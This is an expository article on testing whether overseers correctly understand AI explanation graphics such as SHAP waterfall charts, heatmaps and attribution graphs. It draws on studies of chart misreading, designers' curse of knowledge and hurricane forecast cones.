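# Testing whether overseers understand the graphics that explain AI models

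## What a comprehension test of an explanation graphic measures

An explanation graphic is a picture meant to show how or why an artificial intelligence (AI) model produced its output. A model computes that output from thousands, sometimes billions, of learned numbers. Nobody can follow this arithmetic by eye, so developers condense it into coloured images, bar charts and diagrams. Some of the people who use these pictures are overseers, who must decide, partly from the picture, whether to accept, correct, investigate or stop an AI system. Examples include a fraud analyst who sees a bar chart beside a flagged payment and a safety researcher who traces a language model's answer through a diagram of its internals.

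A comprehension test shows readers the graphic, asks what they conclude from it, and scores their conclusions against answers the tester knows to be right. The hard part is working out which conclusions the graphic supports, and that depends on the method used to make it.

### Graphics an overseer may meet

A heatmap colours the parts of an input, usually an image, by how much each part contributed to the output. If a model labels a photograph "tench", a kind of fish, a patch of red may mark the pixels that contributed most to that label. Methods such as Grad-CAM, LIME and LRP compute the colours in different ways.

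SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) gives each input a number for its contribution to one prediction. A bar chart shows these numbers side by side. In a waterfall chart, each bar starts where the previous one stopped, so the bars lead from the model's average output to its output for one case (Lin and Fukuyama, 2026, *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*).

A feature dashboard is a page about one feature, a pattern of activity inside a model that researchers try to match with a concept. Neuronpedia is a public website that hosts these dashboards. Its documentation page *SAE Features* says that a dashboard contains statistics, the words the feature makes more or less likely, and the texts that activate it most strongly. Readers can also try the feature on their own text, which is useful because, as *Announcing Neuronpedia* warns, the examples that activate a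 feature most strongly can mislead.

An attribution graph is a diagram showing which of a model's internal features influenced which others as it produced one output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for language models at the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) claims only that the graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps a model took.

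### How a waterfall chart adds up

For example, a bank might use a model to predict whether loan applicants will default. The waterfall chart for one applicant is as follows:

| Bar | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | | 0.20 |
| Missed payments | +0.25 | 0.45 |
| Debt | +0.10 | 0.55 |
| Long employment | −0.08 | 0.47 |

The bars end at the predicted risk because SHAP values obey a sum rule. If $f(x)$ is the model's output for this applicant, $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ its average output over a reference set of applicants, and $\phi_i$ the value for input $i$, then

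$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

which here is 0.25 + 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.47 − 0.20.

The rule fixes the total, and SHAP divides it using a method from game theory for splitting a payout among players who earned it together. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values* explains the method by imagining the inputs entering a room in random order. Until an input enters, the software fills its place with values from randomly drawn other applicants. When it enters, the software puts in this applicant's own value and records how much the prediction changes. The change can depend on which inputs are already in the room. The SHAP value is the average change over every possible order, so the 0.25 for missed payments is an average of several numbers that the chart does not show.

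### Where reading can fail

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, regardless of whether readers understand it. Software usually estimates SHAP values from a sample of input combinations, because the number of combinations doubles with each added input. If the estimate for missed payments is 0.25 and the exact value is 0.15, even someone who reads the graphic correctly will be misinformed. Attribution graphs carry a larger risk of such errors. Ameisen and colleagues trace a "replacement model", a more readable approximation of the original, and their largest one for a small 18-layer model picked the same next word as the original on only half of the test prompts. They add corrections to each graph so that the outputs match exactly on that prompt, but note that the replacement model may still produce those outputs through different mechanisms.

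A graphic is illegible when readers cannot make out its marks. According to SHAP's *waterfall plot* documentation, the chart shows ten rows by default and combines the least influential inputs into one of them. That row can hide an input that an overseer particularly wants to check, such as a postcode. An attribution graph often keeps hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows after pruning, which Ameisen and colleagues call too much to interpret all at once.

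Comprehension fails when readers see every mark on a chart but draw the wrong conclusion, which can easily happen if they mistake the units. For a common type of classifier, SHAP's software draws the chart in log-odds, where zero means a probability of one half. If the loan chart used that scale, its end point of 0.47 would mean a default risk of about 62%, not 47%.

An overseer can understand a graphic and still make a bad decision. A loan officer may read the chart perfectly but approve a bad loan because the applicant is an old customer. The officer may also misread the chart but refuse the loan for some other, sound reason, so a record of good decisions is weak evidence that anybody understood the graphic.

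*See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between legibility, readability (how easily a reader can process the content once it is visible) and interpretability (how well the content supports reasoning about the model). A test that scores readers' conclusions measures readability and interpretability together, since a failure of either could cause a wrong answer.

A comprehension test should not measure fidelity, or how accurately an explanation represents the model, and testers can prevent fidelity from affecting the results. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) explained only decision trees and logistic regressions, which are simple enough that the researchers could check every explanation against the model. Participants' mistakes therefore could not have come from unfaithful explanations.

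### Three questions about the loan

Suppose the bank shows the chart to a loan officer and asks:

- What default risk did the model predict for this applicant?
- What risk would it predict if the applicant had missed no payments?
- Which input matters most to the model across all applicants?

The officer can read the predicted risk, 0.47, off the end of the chart. The risk without missed payments may not be 0.47 − 0.25 = 0.22, although that answer is tempting. The table below shows three invented models that would all produce this chart. Long employment always lowers the risk by 0.08 in all three, but each combines missed payments and debt differently.

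| Model | Payments enter before debt | Payments enter after debt | Bar on the chart | Risk with other applicants' payment records filled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs act separately | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.22 |
| Debt counts only alongside missed payments | +0.15 | +0.35 | +0.25 | 0.12 |
| Debt adds nothing once payments are missed | +0.35 | +0.15 | +0.25 | 0.32 |

The debt bar is also 0.10 in all three cases. An officer who has only the chart cannot know which model the bank uses, so they cannot choose between 0.12, 0.22 and 0.32.

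Even where the inputs act separately, subtracting the bar from the predicted risk doesn't give the risk for a clean record. The 0.25 compares this applicant with the average applicant, who may also have missed payments. If each missed payment adds 0.10 to the risk, this applicant missed three, and the average is half a payment, then the bar is 0.10 × (3 − 0.5) = 0.25. A clean record would lower the risk by 0.30, to 0.17, but subtracting the bar gives 0.22.

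Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a person who has only the SHAP values cannot in general beat random guessing on questions about what the model would do if an input changed. A positive value does not even imply that raising the input would raise the output. The theorem concerns the worst case over a class of models and does not apply to simple linear models, but the researchers also found average-case failures in experiments with eight standard datasets. SHAP's documentation includes a milder example, a chart for a model that predicts income, in which a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers one person's predicted chance of earning over $50,000. According to the documentation, the chart cannot show the effect of changing that gain, so readers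 are referred to a scatter plot of many people.

The chart can't answer the question about all applicants because it covers only one person. If one applicant in twenty has a payment record this bad and the rest have clean ones, missed payments might contribute +0.25 for that applicant and about −0.013 for each of the others, an average absolute contribution of 0.025. Debt that moved everybody's risk up or down by 0.06 would matter more than twice as much overall, although its bar is shorter here. The question needs a bar chart of each input's average absolute SHAP value across many cases, which Lin and Fukuyama use for this purpose.

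The correct answer to both questions is therefore "cannot tell from this chart". Answering 0.22 or "missed payments" is over-interpretation, which means drawing a conclusion that the explanation does not support. The answer includes "from this chart" because an experienced officer might know from elsewhere that missed payments dominate, and would then be right about the model without having learned it from the graphic.

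Readers can make the same mistake with other graphics. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the resulting graph showed almost no influence from the word "National". The researchers suspect that the word worked mainly through the model's attention patterns (which govern what information moves from one word's position to another), which their method does not explain. A reader unaware of this limitation could easily conclude that the model barely used the word.

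### Ratings are a different measurement

Many evaluations of explanation graphics measure readers' opinions. Readers may vote for the graphic they like best, rate how confident they are in an answer, or rate how well they think they understood the graphic. These opinions are easy to collect because none of them requires a right answer.

People may also prefer a different explanation from the one they perform best with. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) proposes a new way of marking the influential regions of an image. In its user study, 43 people named the object in images that an explanation method had partly masked, and also voted for the best explanation. They named 91.7% of the objects correctly with Grad-CAM, the highest score, but preferred it in only 15.2% of trials. The paper's own method scored 89.7% and won 60.1% of the votes. The two-point gap in accuracy could be noise, but the four-to-one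 preference in the opposite direction shows that participants were judging something other than how well the graphic helped them.

Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in the heatmap study by Labarta and colleagues, which had 455 participants. Mean confidence was 73%, while mean accuracy was 51.4%. On average, participants accepted about 70% of correct answers and about 67% of incorrect ones, so the heatmaps hardly helped them tell the two apart. Xuan and colleagues likewise found that people who over-interpreted a bar chart of input importance were more confident than people who recognised its limits.

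This makes confidence worth recording next to a score, because an overseer who is wrong and certain has little reason to ask for help, but confidence cannot replace the score. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of SHAP-style charts in fraud review, analysts submit a decision on each case, then separately rate their confidence and say whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

### Quizzes and prediction tasks

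Comprehension tests take two main forms. In a quiz, readers judge statements that the tester has written about the graphic. Xuan and colleagues gave participants two statements per explanation, with the options "true", "false" and "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation settled one statement and left the other open. For example, one bar chart showed how important each medical measurement was to a model overall. An open statement was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. The chart didn't show whether a measurement raised or lowered the predicted risk, so "cannot infer" was correct. The loan questions above follow this pattern. A quiz needs both kinds of statement, because if all were open, a reader could get full marks by always choosing "cannot infer".

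In a prediction task, readers use the explanation to work out what the model will do. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two versions. In forward simulation, readers get an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also get the output and say what would have to change for the model to produce a different one. The loan officer might study charts for twenty applicants and then predict the model's risk score for a twenty-first from a chart with its end point hidden.

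A prediction task is closer to what many overseers need, because someone who can predict a model's behaviour can notice when it misbehaves. But a reader may understand a graphic perfectly and still score low. Counterfactual simulation with a waterfall chart, for example, requires information that Bilodeau and colleagues showed SHAP values lack. A reader can also score high without learning anything about the model. *MorphoSHAP* calls its guessing game forward simulation, but it asked participants what object was in the picture, which matches the model's output only when the model is right, and people can recognise a dog from a visible ear alone. A quiz avoids these problems but catches only the misreadings its writer thought of.

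### Who takes the test

Doshi-Velez and Kim also sorted evaluations by who takes part and what they do. Their most demanding level, application-grounded evaluation, has real users do real tasks, such as doctors diagnosing patients or loan officers deciding applications. The task can be shortened if domain experts still carry it out. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task. Lay participants can replace the experts, which makes the study cheaper and the pool of participants larger. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. It scores the explanation on a formal property, such as how few inputs it mentions, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once human studies have validated that kind of explanation.

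Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that a study's claim should match its type of evaluation, and they listed as an open problem which features of the real task a simplified stand-in must preserve. They also proposed, as a hypothesis to test, that a user's expertise changes what kind of explanation works.

Lay participants are sometimes the intended users of an explanation rather than stand-ins for them. Xuan and colleagues recruited 200 people online, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The imagined product was a home health monitor for the general public, so these participants were its intended users. If a bank cited the same results as evidence about its loan officers, the participants would be stand-ins, and the bank would need some reason to think that loan officers misread charts in the same way.

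## Studies of how well designers judge what readers will see

A bank could skip the comprehension test if the people who designed its loan chart could predict how loan officers would read it. Designers make such predictions whenever they choose a chart, usually without checking them. One reason to doubt these predictions is the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of imagining how something looks to someone who doesn't know what you know. *The Curse of Knowledge in Visual Data Communication* (Xiong, van Weelden and Franconeri, 2019) describes an example from 1990 in which people tapped the rhythm of familiar songs, such as "Happy Birthday", and listeners tried to name them. The tappers, who could hear the melody in their heads, expected listeners to identify about 50% of the songs, but listeners, who heard only the taps, identified about 3%.

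### Predicting what strangers will notice

Xiong and colleagues looked for the same problem with graphs. In their first experiment, 18 university students read a story about an election and then saw a line graph of opinion polls for four parties. In the story, a party lost voters to a rival after one debate and won them back after another. The researchers wrote three versions about different pairs of parties, so that each drew attention to a different part of the same graph. Students first saw the graph with that part highlighted, then received a plain copy.

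The researchers told the students that 100 people who had not read the story would see the plain copy. They asked them to ignore the story and predict the five things those people would find most noticeable. The students then rated how noticeable they themselves found those five things, and matched them to a list of five features the researchers had chosen in advance. The researchers call a feature "primed" if the story that the student read had highlighted it.

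A feature scored 5 if the student predicted strangers would notice it first, 4 if second, and so on, down to 0 if the student did not predict it. Three more experiments changed the setup and used new students.

| Experiment | Students | Mean score, primed features | Mean score, other features | Correlation with students' own impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line graph, story and highlighting | 18 | 2.63 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
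| Line graph, story without highlighting | 29 | 2.48 | 1.79 | 0.31 |
| Line graph, only patterns involving two or more parties | 21 | 3.26 | 1.80 | 0.43 |
| Bar graph, new stories | 17 | 4.29 | 3.38 | 0.65 |

In all four experiments, students expected strangers to notice the primed features more than other features, and the difference was statistically significant. Highlighting probably made the bias worse. The gap between primed and other features was 1.76 points with highlighting and 0.69 without it, although different students took part each time.

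The last column shows that students tended to predict that others would notice what they themselves found noticeable. That alone doesn't prove a bias, because if a sharp peak stands out to everybody, a perfect judge of other people would show the same correlation. The comparison between stories is better evidence, because the researchers assigned the stories at random and every student predicted the reactions of the same strangers.

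But the researchers report no answers from strangers, and they say they never tested which features stand out to people who have read none of the stories. The experiments therefore show that knowledge changed the students' predictions, but not how wrong those predictions were. Students who had read different stories made different predictions about the same audience, so they could not all have been right, but those who had read one of the stories might have been. The tapping experiment is stronger in this respect because it tested the listeners as well as the tappers.

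The students were also a poor substitute for experts, because they had spent a few minutes with an invented story rather than years working with data, and none of them had made the graph. Xiong and colleagues predict that the curse of knowledge would be stronger in people who present their own graphs, since they know the data better, but they did not test this. They also chose the analysis for the first experiment after collecting the data, which makes it easier to find an effect by chance. The later experiments are more convincing because they applied the same analysis to new students. Even in those experiments, some students did not favour the primed features, and the researchers could not tell whether they had resisted the bias or their answers were noise.

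The students were told to set aside what they knew, but this didn't prevent their errors. Tullis and Feder (2022) give a possible reason. They asked people to estimate what novices knew about a set of facts while the estimators were learning those facts themselves. Learning made the estimators' own experience a worse guide to what novices knew, and they relied on it less as they studied. When the researchers reduced that reliance experimentally, the estimates did not become more accurate. Tullis and Feder conclude that the estimators lacked useful cues about what other people knew. Their experiments concerned facts rather than pictures, but if the same holds for graphics, designers need information about readers, because trying harder to think like a beginner won't fix the problem.

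### Professionals against crowdworkers

Xiong, Setlur and colleagues (2021) ran a more direct test in *Visual Arrangements of Bar Charts Influence Comparisons in Viewer Takeaways*. They recorded what readers took from a set of charts, then asked professionals to choose between the same designs.

Each chart had six bars, showing for example the sales of two ice cream flavours in three markets. The researchers drew the bars in four arrangements:

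- **Adjacent:** each flavour has its own panel, and the panels sit side by side.
- **Vertical:** each flavour has its own panel, and one panel sits above the other.
- **Overlaid:** the flavours share one axis, with the two bars for each market next to each other.
- **Stacked:** the bar for one flavour sits on top of the bar for the other.

The readers were 74 crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks. Each saw eight charts, wrote two takeaways for each, and marked the bars they meant. The researchers added the marking step after pilot studies in which they could not tell from the sentences alone what people had compared. Two researchers sorted the resulting 1,100 comparisons into twelve types and agreed on 89.5%.

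The professionals were 45 volunteers from the software companies Adobe and Tableau. For each of five comparisons, they chose the arrangement they thought would best lead a reader to make that comparison spontaneously.

| Comparison goal | Arrangement that most encouraged it among crowdworkers | Professionals' choice |
|---|---|---|
| The two flavours within one market | No difference | Stacked or vertical (the paper is inconsistent) |
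| One market with the others, counting both flavours | Overlaid | Stacked |
| The lowest bar with all other bars | Overlaid | Overlaid |
| One flavour in two markets | Vertical | Overlaid |
| One flavour overall with the other | No difference | No clear preference |

For the first goal, the professionals chose the vertical arrangement according to the paper's summary table, but the stacked one according to its text. Either way, their choice did not match the crowdworkers' behaviour, because no arrangement made crowdworkers more likely to compare the flavours within a market.

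The two groups therefore agreed on two of the five goals. This count treats all disagreements as equally important, but a professional's preference does no harm when all four arrangements work equally well. The arrangement made a difference to crowdworkers for only three goals, and the professionals chose the most effective arrangement for just one of those. That is a poor result, but three goals are too few to estimate a general success rate.

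The researchers also measured what people compared, not how accurately they compared it. A reader who already knows which two bars to compare may compare them best in an arrangement that would not have prompted the comparison. The professionals might have been thinking of that reader, although the researchers had asked them about spontaneous comparison.

The study also used "professional" loosely. Of those who described their background, 22 were visualisation researchers or analysts who often used visualisations, seven had taken a design course, and only three reported working in visualisation design and development. A group of only working designers might have done better. Xiong and colleagues say the professionals' intuitions were generally good, but conclude that researchers should keep testing designs instead of relying on those intuitions alone.

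### Intended and received messages

A news chart usually has a point, so researchers can ask its designer what the point is and ask readers what they think it is. In *The Gulf of Interpretation*, Knoll, Möller and colleagues (2025) did this with seven professionals who make charts for the general public and average about 13 years' experience. The researchers selected eight of the professionals' published charts. They had stated the intended message of each one and labelled it simple or complex. Forty-two readers aged 15 to 95 then wrote down what they thought the main message was, though not every reader saw every chart.

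The researchers used their own judgement to compare the messages and did not report how many matched. They found that in most cases readers understood the essential message but differed on details. Designers did better here than the bar chart results might suggest.

One of the failures looks very much like a curse of knowledge. A designer made a chart of people starting new jobs, partly to show whether the labour market was recovering from COVID-19. No reader mentioned the pandemic, because nothing on the chart referred to it. The designer probably had it so firmly in mind that mentioning it seemed unnecessary.

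The designers' labels were right on average. Readers rated the four "simple" charts easier to understand and explain than the four "complex" ones. However, readers drew correct messages from one of the simple charts, a stacked bar chart of the gender pay gap, only about 70% of the time, compared with about 85% for three of the complex charts. Someone who has to approve one particular graphic therefore can't rely much on designers being right on average.

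Designers may also judge readers correctly and then ignore that judgement. In a follow-up workshop, the seven designers sketched charts to show how voters had moved between parties from one election to the next. Six drew Sankey diagrams, which show these movements as bands of different widths, although they knew that readers often struggle with them. One said she would usually avoid a static Sankey diagram because it might overwhelm people, but she used it because it was the most popular chart for elections.

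*Do You See What I See?* (Quadri, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counted matches between what charts' designers had wanted to communicate and what readers described. Twenty-four people, most of them students, described twelve charts each, giving 288 descriptions.

| Match with the designer's aim | Descriptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 117 | 41% |
| General idea but not the specific pattern | 26 | 9% |
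| Partial | 67 | 23% |
| None | 78 | 27% |

The 41% describes how well the designs worked without their titles and captions, so it does not show that published charts fail 59% of the time. Quadri and colleagues rebuilt each chart with different data and removed its title and caption so that words would not steer participants towards a conclusion. Newspaper designers rely on those words, so the test was harder than the one they had prepared for. The researchers also inferred the designers' aims from the articles that accompanied the original charts instead of asking the designers.

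That condition may be closer to how some overseers see explanation graphics, since a heatmap made by software has no headline that states a conclusion. Participants fully matched the aim in 35 of 72 descriptions of single charts with one category of data, but in only 24 of 72 when the data had several categories spread over several panels. A feature dashboard also spreads its information over several panels, so it is probably closer in complexity to the second group.

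Quadri and colleagues also asked participants what questions each chart could help them answer. These responses matched the designer's aim in 182 of 288 cases. Many people could therefore see that a chart showed a pattern they did not mention when describing it. A designer who asks a colleague "can you see the correlation?" learns whether a reader can find it when prompted, but not whether readers will notice it on their own.

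Readers also differed widely. Ten of the 24 participants produced 92 of the 117 complete matches, while three had no matching descriptions. A designer who tests a graphic on only one or two people could get a very different impression of how clear it is depending on who they are.

### Can other experts replace readers?

*Co-design and test with different audiences*, a University of Vienna guideline based partly on interviews with chart makers, reports that most of them did no structured testing with users, often because they had no time. They relied on comments from editors or peers instead. Several were uneasy about this because, as the guideline puts it, creators "are not neutral stand-ins for the audience".

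Tory and Möller (2005), in *Evaluating Visualizations*, discuss expert review, in which specialists inspect a visualisation and report its problems. They accept that laboratory studies with users can be effective, but stress how much time and money a controlled experiment takes. Expert reviews need fewer participants and tend to produce qualitative results. According to Zuk (2006), Tory and Möller recommend heuristic evaluation, where reviewers check a design against a list of rules of thumb. A reviewer might spot an unlabelled axis or two colours that look alike within minutes, so it would be wasteful to recruit fifty overseers to find such problems.

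But nobody can tell from a list of likely problems how many overseers will misread the graphic. Reviewers may also miss a problem if they share the designer's knowledge. Xiong, van Weelden and Franconeri mention a group of visualisation researchers who designed a bus timetable in the style of a Mondrian painting and hung it in a school cafeteria. The researchers learned only from feedback that many viewers had taken it for art. Another visualisation researcher who knew it was a timetable might well have commented on the colours and missed this problem.

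Adding reviewers helps if their mistakes differ, since the mistakes then tend to cancel out, but not if they all make the same one. Most of the 45 professionals whom Xiong, Setlur and colleagues surveyed favoured the overlaid arrangement for two goals, finding the lowest bar and comparing one flavour in two markets. The crowdworkers' results supported them on the lowest bar but not on the flavour comparison. A team that relied on agreement among reviewers would have been wrong in one of the two cases, though two cases are too few to show how often this happens.

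Experts are poorly placed to judge whether a graphic is clear to somebody who has never seen the data, but much better placed to check whether it is accurate. According to the University of Vienna guideline, fact-checkers at the magazine *Scientific American* compare visualisations with the source data, and staff routinely show the final version to the scientists who supplied the data. Those scientists can catch errors that no reader would notice.

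The reviewer's field of expertise also matters. A fraud analyst who reviews a chart made for fraud analysts is one of its intended users. If she says what she concludes from the chart and somebody checks her answer, she has taken a small comprehension test. But if she predicts what other analysts would conclude, she may be wrong for the same reasons as a designer. Many reviews mix the two, and "this is clear" could mean either that the reviewer finds the chart clear or that she expects other readers to.

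It makes sense to have experts review a graphic first, since that takes few resources and removes obvious faults, and then to test it with readers. Knoll and colleagues give similar advice. They found that designers working together raised points that individuals had missed, but they consider testing the final chart with readers equally important. They suggest a lightweight pilot test because newsrooms have little time.

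### Researchers who judge their own graphics

None of these studies included interpretability researchers, who develop methods for explaining what happens inside AI models. The argument for doubting their judgement of their own graphics therefore relies on analogy, but it is fairly strong.

Students who had read one short story could not set it aside when they looked at a poll graph. A researcher who has built an attribution graph may have spent days reading the texts that activate each feature, writing the labels and working out which path matters. That path may then stand out to her as plainly as the highlighted lines did to the students. A safety officer who opens the same diagram for the first time sees hundreds of nodes and may not notice the path.

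The missing pandemic also has a counterpart in graphics that explain AI models. Ameisen and colleagues could make sense of their acronym graph, in which "National" has almost no effect, because they knew what their method leaves out, but the graph doesn't show this. A waterfall chart in log-odds also relies on knowledge that it doesn't show, and its maker may have stopped noticing the units long ago. Researchers can write such facts beside the graphic without running any test, but they may not realise which ones to include.

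The analogy is weaker when a graphic stays within the team that made it. Colleagues who use the same method every day share most of the maker's knowledge, so she may guess correctly what they will see. She is more likely to misjudge what an overseer in another department or organisation will see, especially if the graphic's success among colleagues has convinced her that it is clear.

Comparing the message a designer intended with the one readers received also suits some explanation graphics better than others. It works for a figure in an incident report, because the author can state the figure's message in advance. A feature dashboard is often a tool for exploring, and the person who built it may not know what any particular page will show. For such a dashboard, the tester has to compare readers' conclusions with facts about the model instead.

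The largest gap in this evidence is that the experiments on graphs mostly concern what readers notice or mention. A loan officer who notices the debt bar first may still answer every question about the chart correctly. None of these researchers asked designers to predict scores on a comprehension test and then compared the predictions with the results. Anybody who runs such a test could add this with little extra work by having the designers write down beforehand what share of overseers they expect to answer each question correctly. If their predictions were accurate for several different graphics, that would be a reason to trust them on the next one without a full test.

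## Comprehension tests of statistical graphics with lay readers

Designers can only guess what readers will conclude from a graphic until someone shows it to readers and asks. Most of the tests in this section used naive readers, people with no special knowledge of the subject or of the kind of graphic. Many people misread the weather maps, bar charts and line charts in these tests, even though such graphics should be easier to read than a diagram of a language model's internals.

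### What the hurricane cone means

When a hurricane threatens the United States, the National Hurricane Center publishes a map on which a white cone spreads out from the storm's current position. The Center introduced the cone in 2002. According to Millet, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Impact of Visualization Design on Non-Expert Interpretation of Hurricane Forecast*, the media and the public still use it more than any newer hurricane graphic. Forecasters build it in three steps:

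1. They forecast where the storm's centre will be at several times over the next five days.
2. For each of those times, they check how far off their forecasts were in the previous five years, and find the distance that 67% of the errors stayed within.
3. They draw a circle with that radius around each forecast position and join the circles into a cone.

The cone on a storm forecast map widens because forecasts for five days ahead have been less accurate than forecasts for tomorrow. It shows only the likely path of the storm's centre, which has about a one in three chance of ending up outside the cone. Rain and wind can reach much further.

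The cone's width also doesn't depend on the size of the storm, because forecasters use the same past errors for small and large storms. The 2026 cone is 4% to 8% smaller than the 2025 cone, according to WBRZ's *Hurricane Season 2026* (2026), a local news report. It shrank because forecasts have improved.

### How many people see a growing storm

The main experiment in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) included about 180 students at the University of Utah. Half saw the cone, and the rest saw an ensemble display, which draws many possible storm tracks as separate lines.

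On each of 72 trials, the map showed an oil rig and the storm's current size or wind speed. The students had to assume that the storm would hit the rig, then choose its size or wind speed on arrival from a nine-step scale. Neither graphic showed how the storm's size or wind speed would change, so the researchers treated "no change" as the accurate answer. For rigs near the centre of the forecast, cone viewers predicted 0.69 steps more growth in the storm's size than ensemble viewers did, and 0.85 steps more growth in its wind speed.

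The students then said whether they agreed with some statements about the display. Two of these concerned size and uncertainty:

| Statement | Correct? | Cone viewers who agreed | Ensemble viewers who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The display shows the hurricane growing over time | No | 70% | 39% |
| The display shows forecasters becoming less certain of the path over time | Yes | 39% | 53% |

More cone viewers agreed with the false statement than with the true one, even though the true one describes what the cone is for. A general tendency to agree can't explain this, since cone viewers agreed with the true statement less often than ensemble viewers did. But the cone doesn't account for all of the 70%, because 39% of ensemble viewers, who saw no widening outline, also said the storm was growing. Some people may expect hurricanes to grow, and 72 questions about size or wind speed could have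 encouraged the idea.

The percentages also depend on who took the test. Only 3% of the students had experienced a hurricane, and 7% had lived in a region that hurricanes affect. The experiment therefore shows that the misreading is common among people new to the cone. It can't show whether a Florida emergency manager who has used the cone for ten seasons makes the same mistake, but its question would be a good starting point for testing emergency managers.

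Padilla and colleagues suggest that graphics with a drawn boundary work best when readers cannot mistake it for a physical one. This is hard on a map, where the other outlines all mark real places. A heatmap laid over a photograph could cause similar confusion, because a reader might take the edge of a red patch for the edge of an object that the model recognised. This is a guess, but a tester could check it with one question.

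### Attempts to fix the cone

Changing what is inside the cone may not stop viewers from thinking that the storm is growing. Padilla and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from their group that tested three versions of the cone, all with a widening outline: one with a line down the middle, one without it, and one with colour that varied with the storm's likely position. Viewers of all three were more likely than ensemble viewers to say that the storm was growing.

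The ensemble display has no outline, but it causes a different error, in which viewers overestimate the danger to a place because a line crosses it. The lines are only a sample of the tracks the storm could take, so the danger depends on how densely they cluster, not on whether one crosses a particular place. Padilla and colleagues showed 43 students pairs of oil rigs and asked which would suffer more damage. The correct answer was always the rig closer to the centre of the forecast. Students chose the farther rig in 12 of 688 trials when a line crossed the closer one, but in 304 of 688 when a line crossed the farther one instead. The error persisted in a repeat with 35 new students who could also answer "equal damage".

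Which graphic is better therefore depends on what people need to decide. The lines are less likely to mislead people about whether the storm is growing, but a line running through a town may mislead them about whether that town is in danger.

Millet and colleagues tried two other redesigns, aimed at a different misreading, in which people feel safe just outside the cone's edge. The first blurred the edge and added text explaining how to read the cone. The second used darker shading where the storm's centre was more likely to go, and moved the official storm alerts to separate maps.

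Forty-three university students then used the original cone and both redesigns to predict where nine past storms would go, dividing 100 points among eight compass directions for each storm. The researchers compared their answers with those of three experienced hurricane forecasters. Neither redesign brought the students' answers closer to the forecasters' answers.

This is a useful warning, because the researchers had reviewed earlier studies of the cone and held eight focus groups in South Florida. Without the test, they might reasonably have assumed that their designs were clearer. However, a study with 43 people can miss a small improvement. The score also measured only where students expected the storm to go, not whether fewer of them read the cone as a growing storm or felt safe outside its edge.

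For 2026, the National Hurricane Center changed its cone map to show storm alerts for inland areas as well as the coast. According to WLRN's *See the changes in store for the 2026 hurricane season* (2026), the Center tried this for several seasons and found "strong support", which measures opinion rather than comprehension.

The Center is also trying out a cone that covers 90% of likely paths instead of 67%, WBRZ reports. Storm centres should leave this wider cone less often, so people who treat its edge as a safety line will be wrong about the centre less often. But unless the cone's outline stops widening over time, there is little reason to expect fewer people to misread it as a growing storm.

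### Missing a pattern among four bars

The cone is an unusual graphic, so people might do better with a simple bar chart. In *Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph*, Boger and Franconeri (2024) tested this with graphs of only four or six bars. Each graph contained something that made no sense, such as a child getting shorter with age.

Participants read a short introduction and studied the empty axes for as long as they liked. The bars then appeared for 15 seconds. The researchers had asked participants to remember at least two interesting patterns. Afterwards, participants described what they had seen and anything that didn't make sense. Finally, they said whether they had noticed the strange pattern, and whether they had noticed a pattern that wasn't in the graph. The researchers excluded anyone who claimed to have seen the absent pattern.

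Each participant saw one graph in one of two layouts. The bars that formed the strange pattern were either close together or further apart.

| Strange pattern | Bars | Missed it, bars apart | Missed it, bars close |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phone battery lasts longer on video calls than on audio calls | 4 | 58% | 32% |
| A burger with fries has fewer calories than the burger alone | 4 | 54% | 24% |
| A child shrinks | 6 | 46% | 13% |
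| A child shrinks (follow-up) | 4 | 44% | 0% |

The first three rows come from experiments with 60 people each, which the researchers had registered in advance. The follow-up was exploratory and had only 40 people. Across the first three, people were about 1.6 times as likely to notice the pattern when its bars were close together. (The paper gives a figure of 1.8 to 3.4, which fits the ratio of people who missed the pattern.)

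Participants who missed the shrinking child hadn't compared the two bars, but they could presumably have understood it, since almost everyone noticed it when the bars were close together. Boger and Franconeri argue that people can compare only one or very few pairs of values at a time, and even four bars form six pairs. The default ten rows of a SHAP waterfall chart form 45 pairs.

This matters for overseers because nobody tells them in advance what is wrong with a case. If a chart shows that a history of missed payments lowered an applicant's predicted risk, the loan officer should ask why. To find out whether officers notice such a bar without prompting, a tester can include a few charts with something odd in them and ask an open question first, as Boger and Franconeri did.

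Their figures probably don't apply directly to loan officers, who may have more than 15 seconds. Experienced officers may also know which bars to check first. But someone who always checks the same bars may be more likely to miss something unexpected in the others. Only a test with loan officers could show which effect is stronger.

### Evidence from national samples

Studies of students and paid online participants can show that a misreading exists, but estimating how common it is among the public requires a sample that resembles the public. For *Measuring Real-World Understanding of Patterns in Data Graphics* (2025), Rice, Bell and colleagues tested 3,176 US adults from a survey panel run by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. All of them saw the same data on older people's living arrangements, about a third as a line chart and the rest as one of two kinds of stacked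 bar chart.

The participants first ticked which of five statements the chart supported, then estimated four values from it. The line chart produced the most accurate estimates but slightly lower scores on the statements, so which chart looked better depended on the measure. The line chart was the only one with gridlines and percentage labels, and these may have helped more than the lines themselves.

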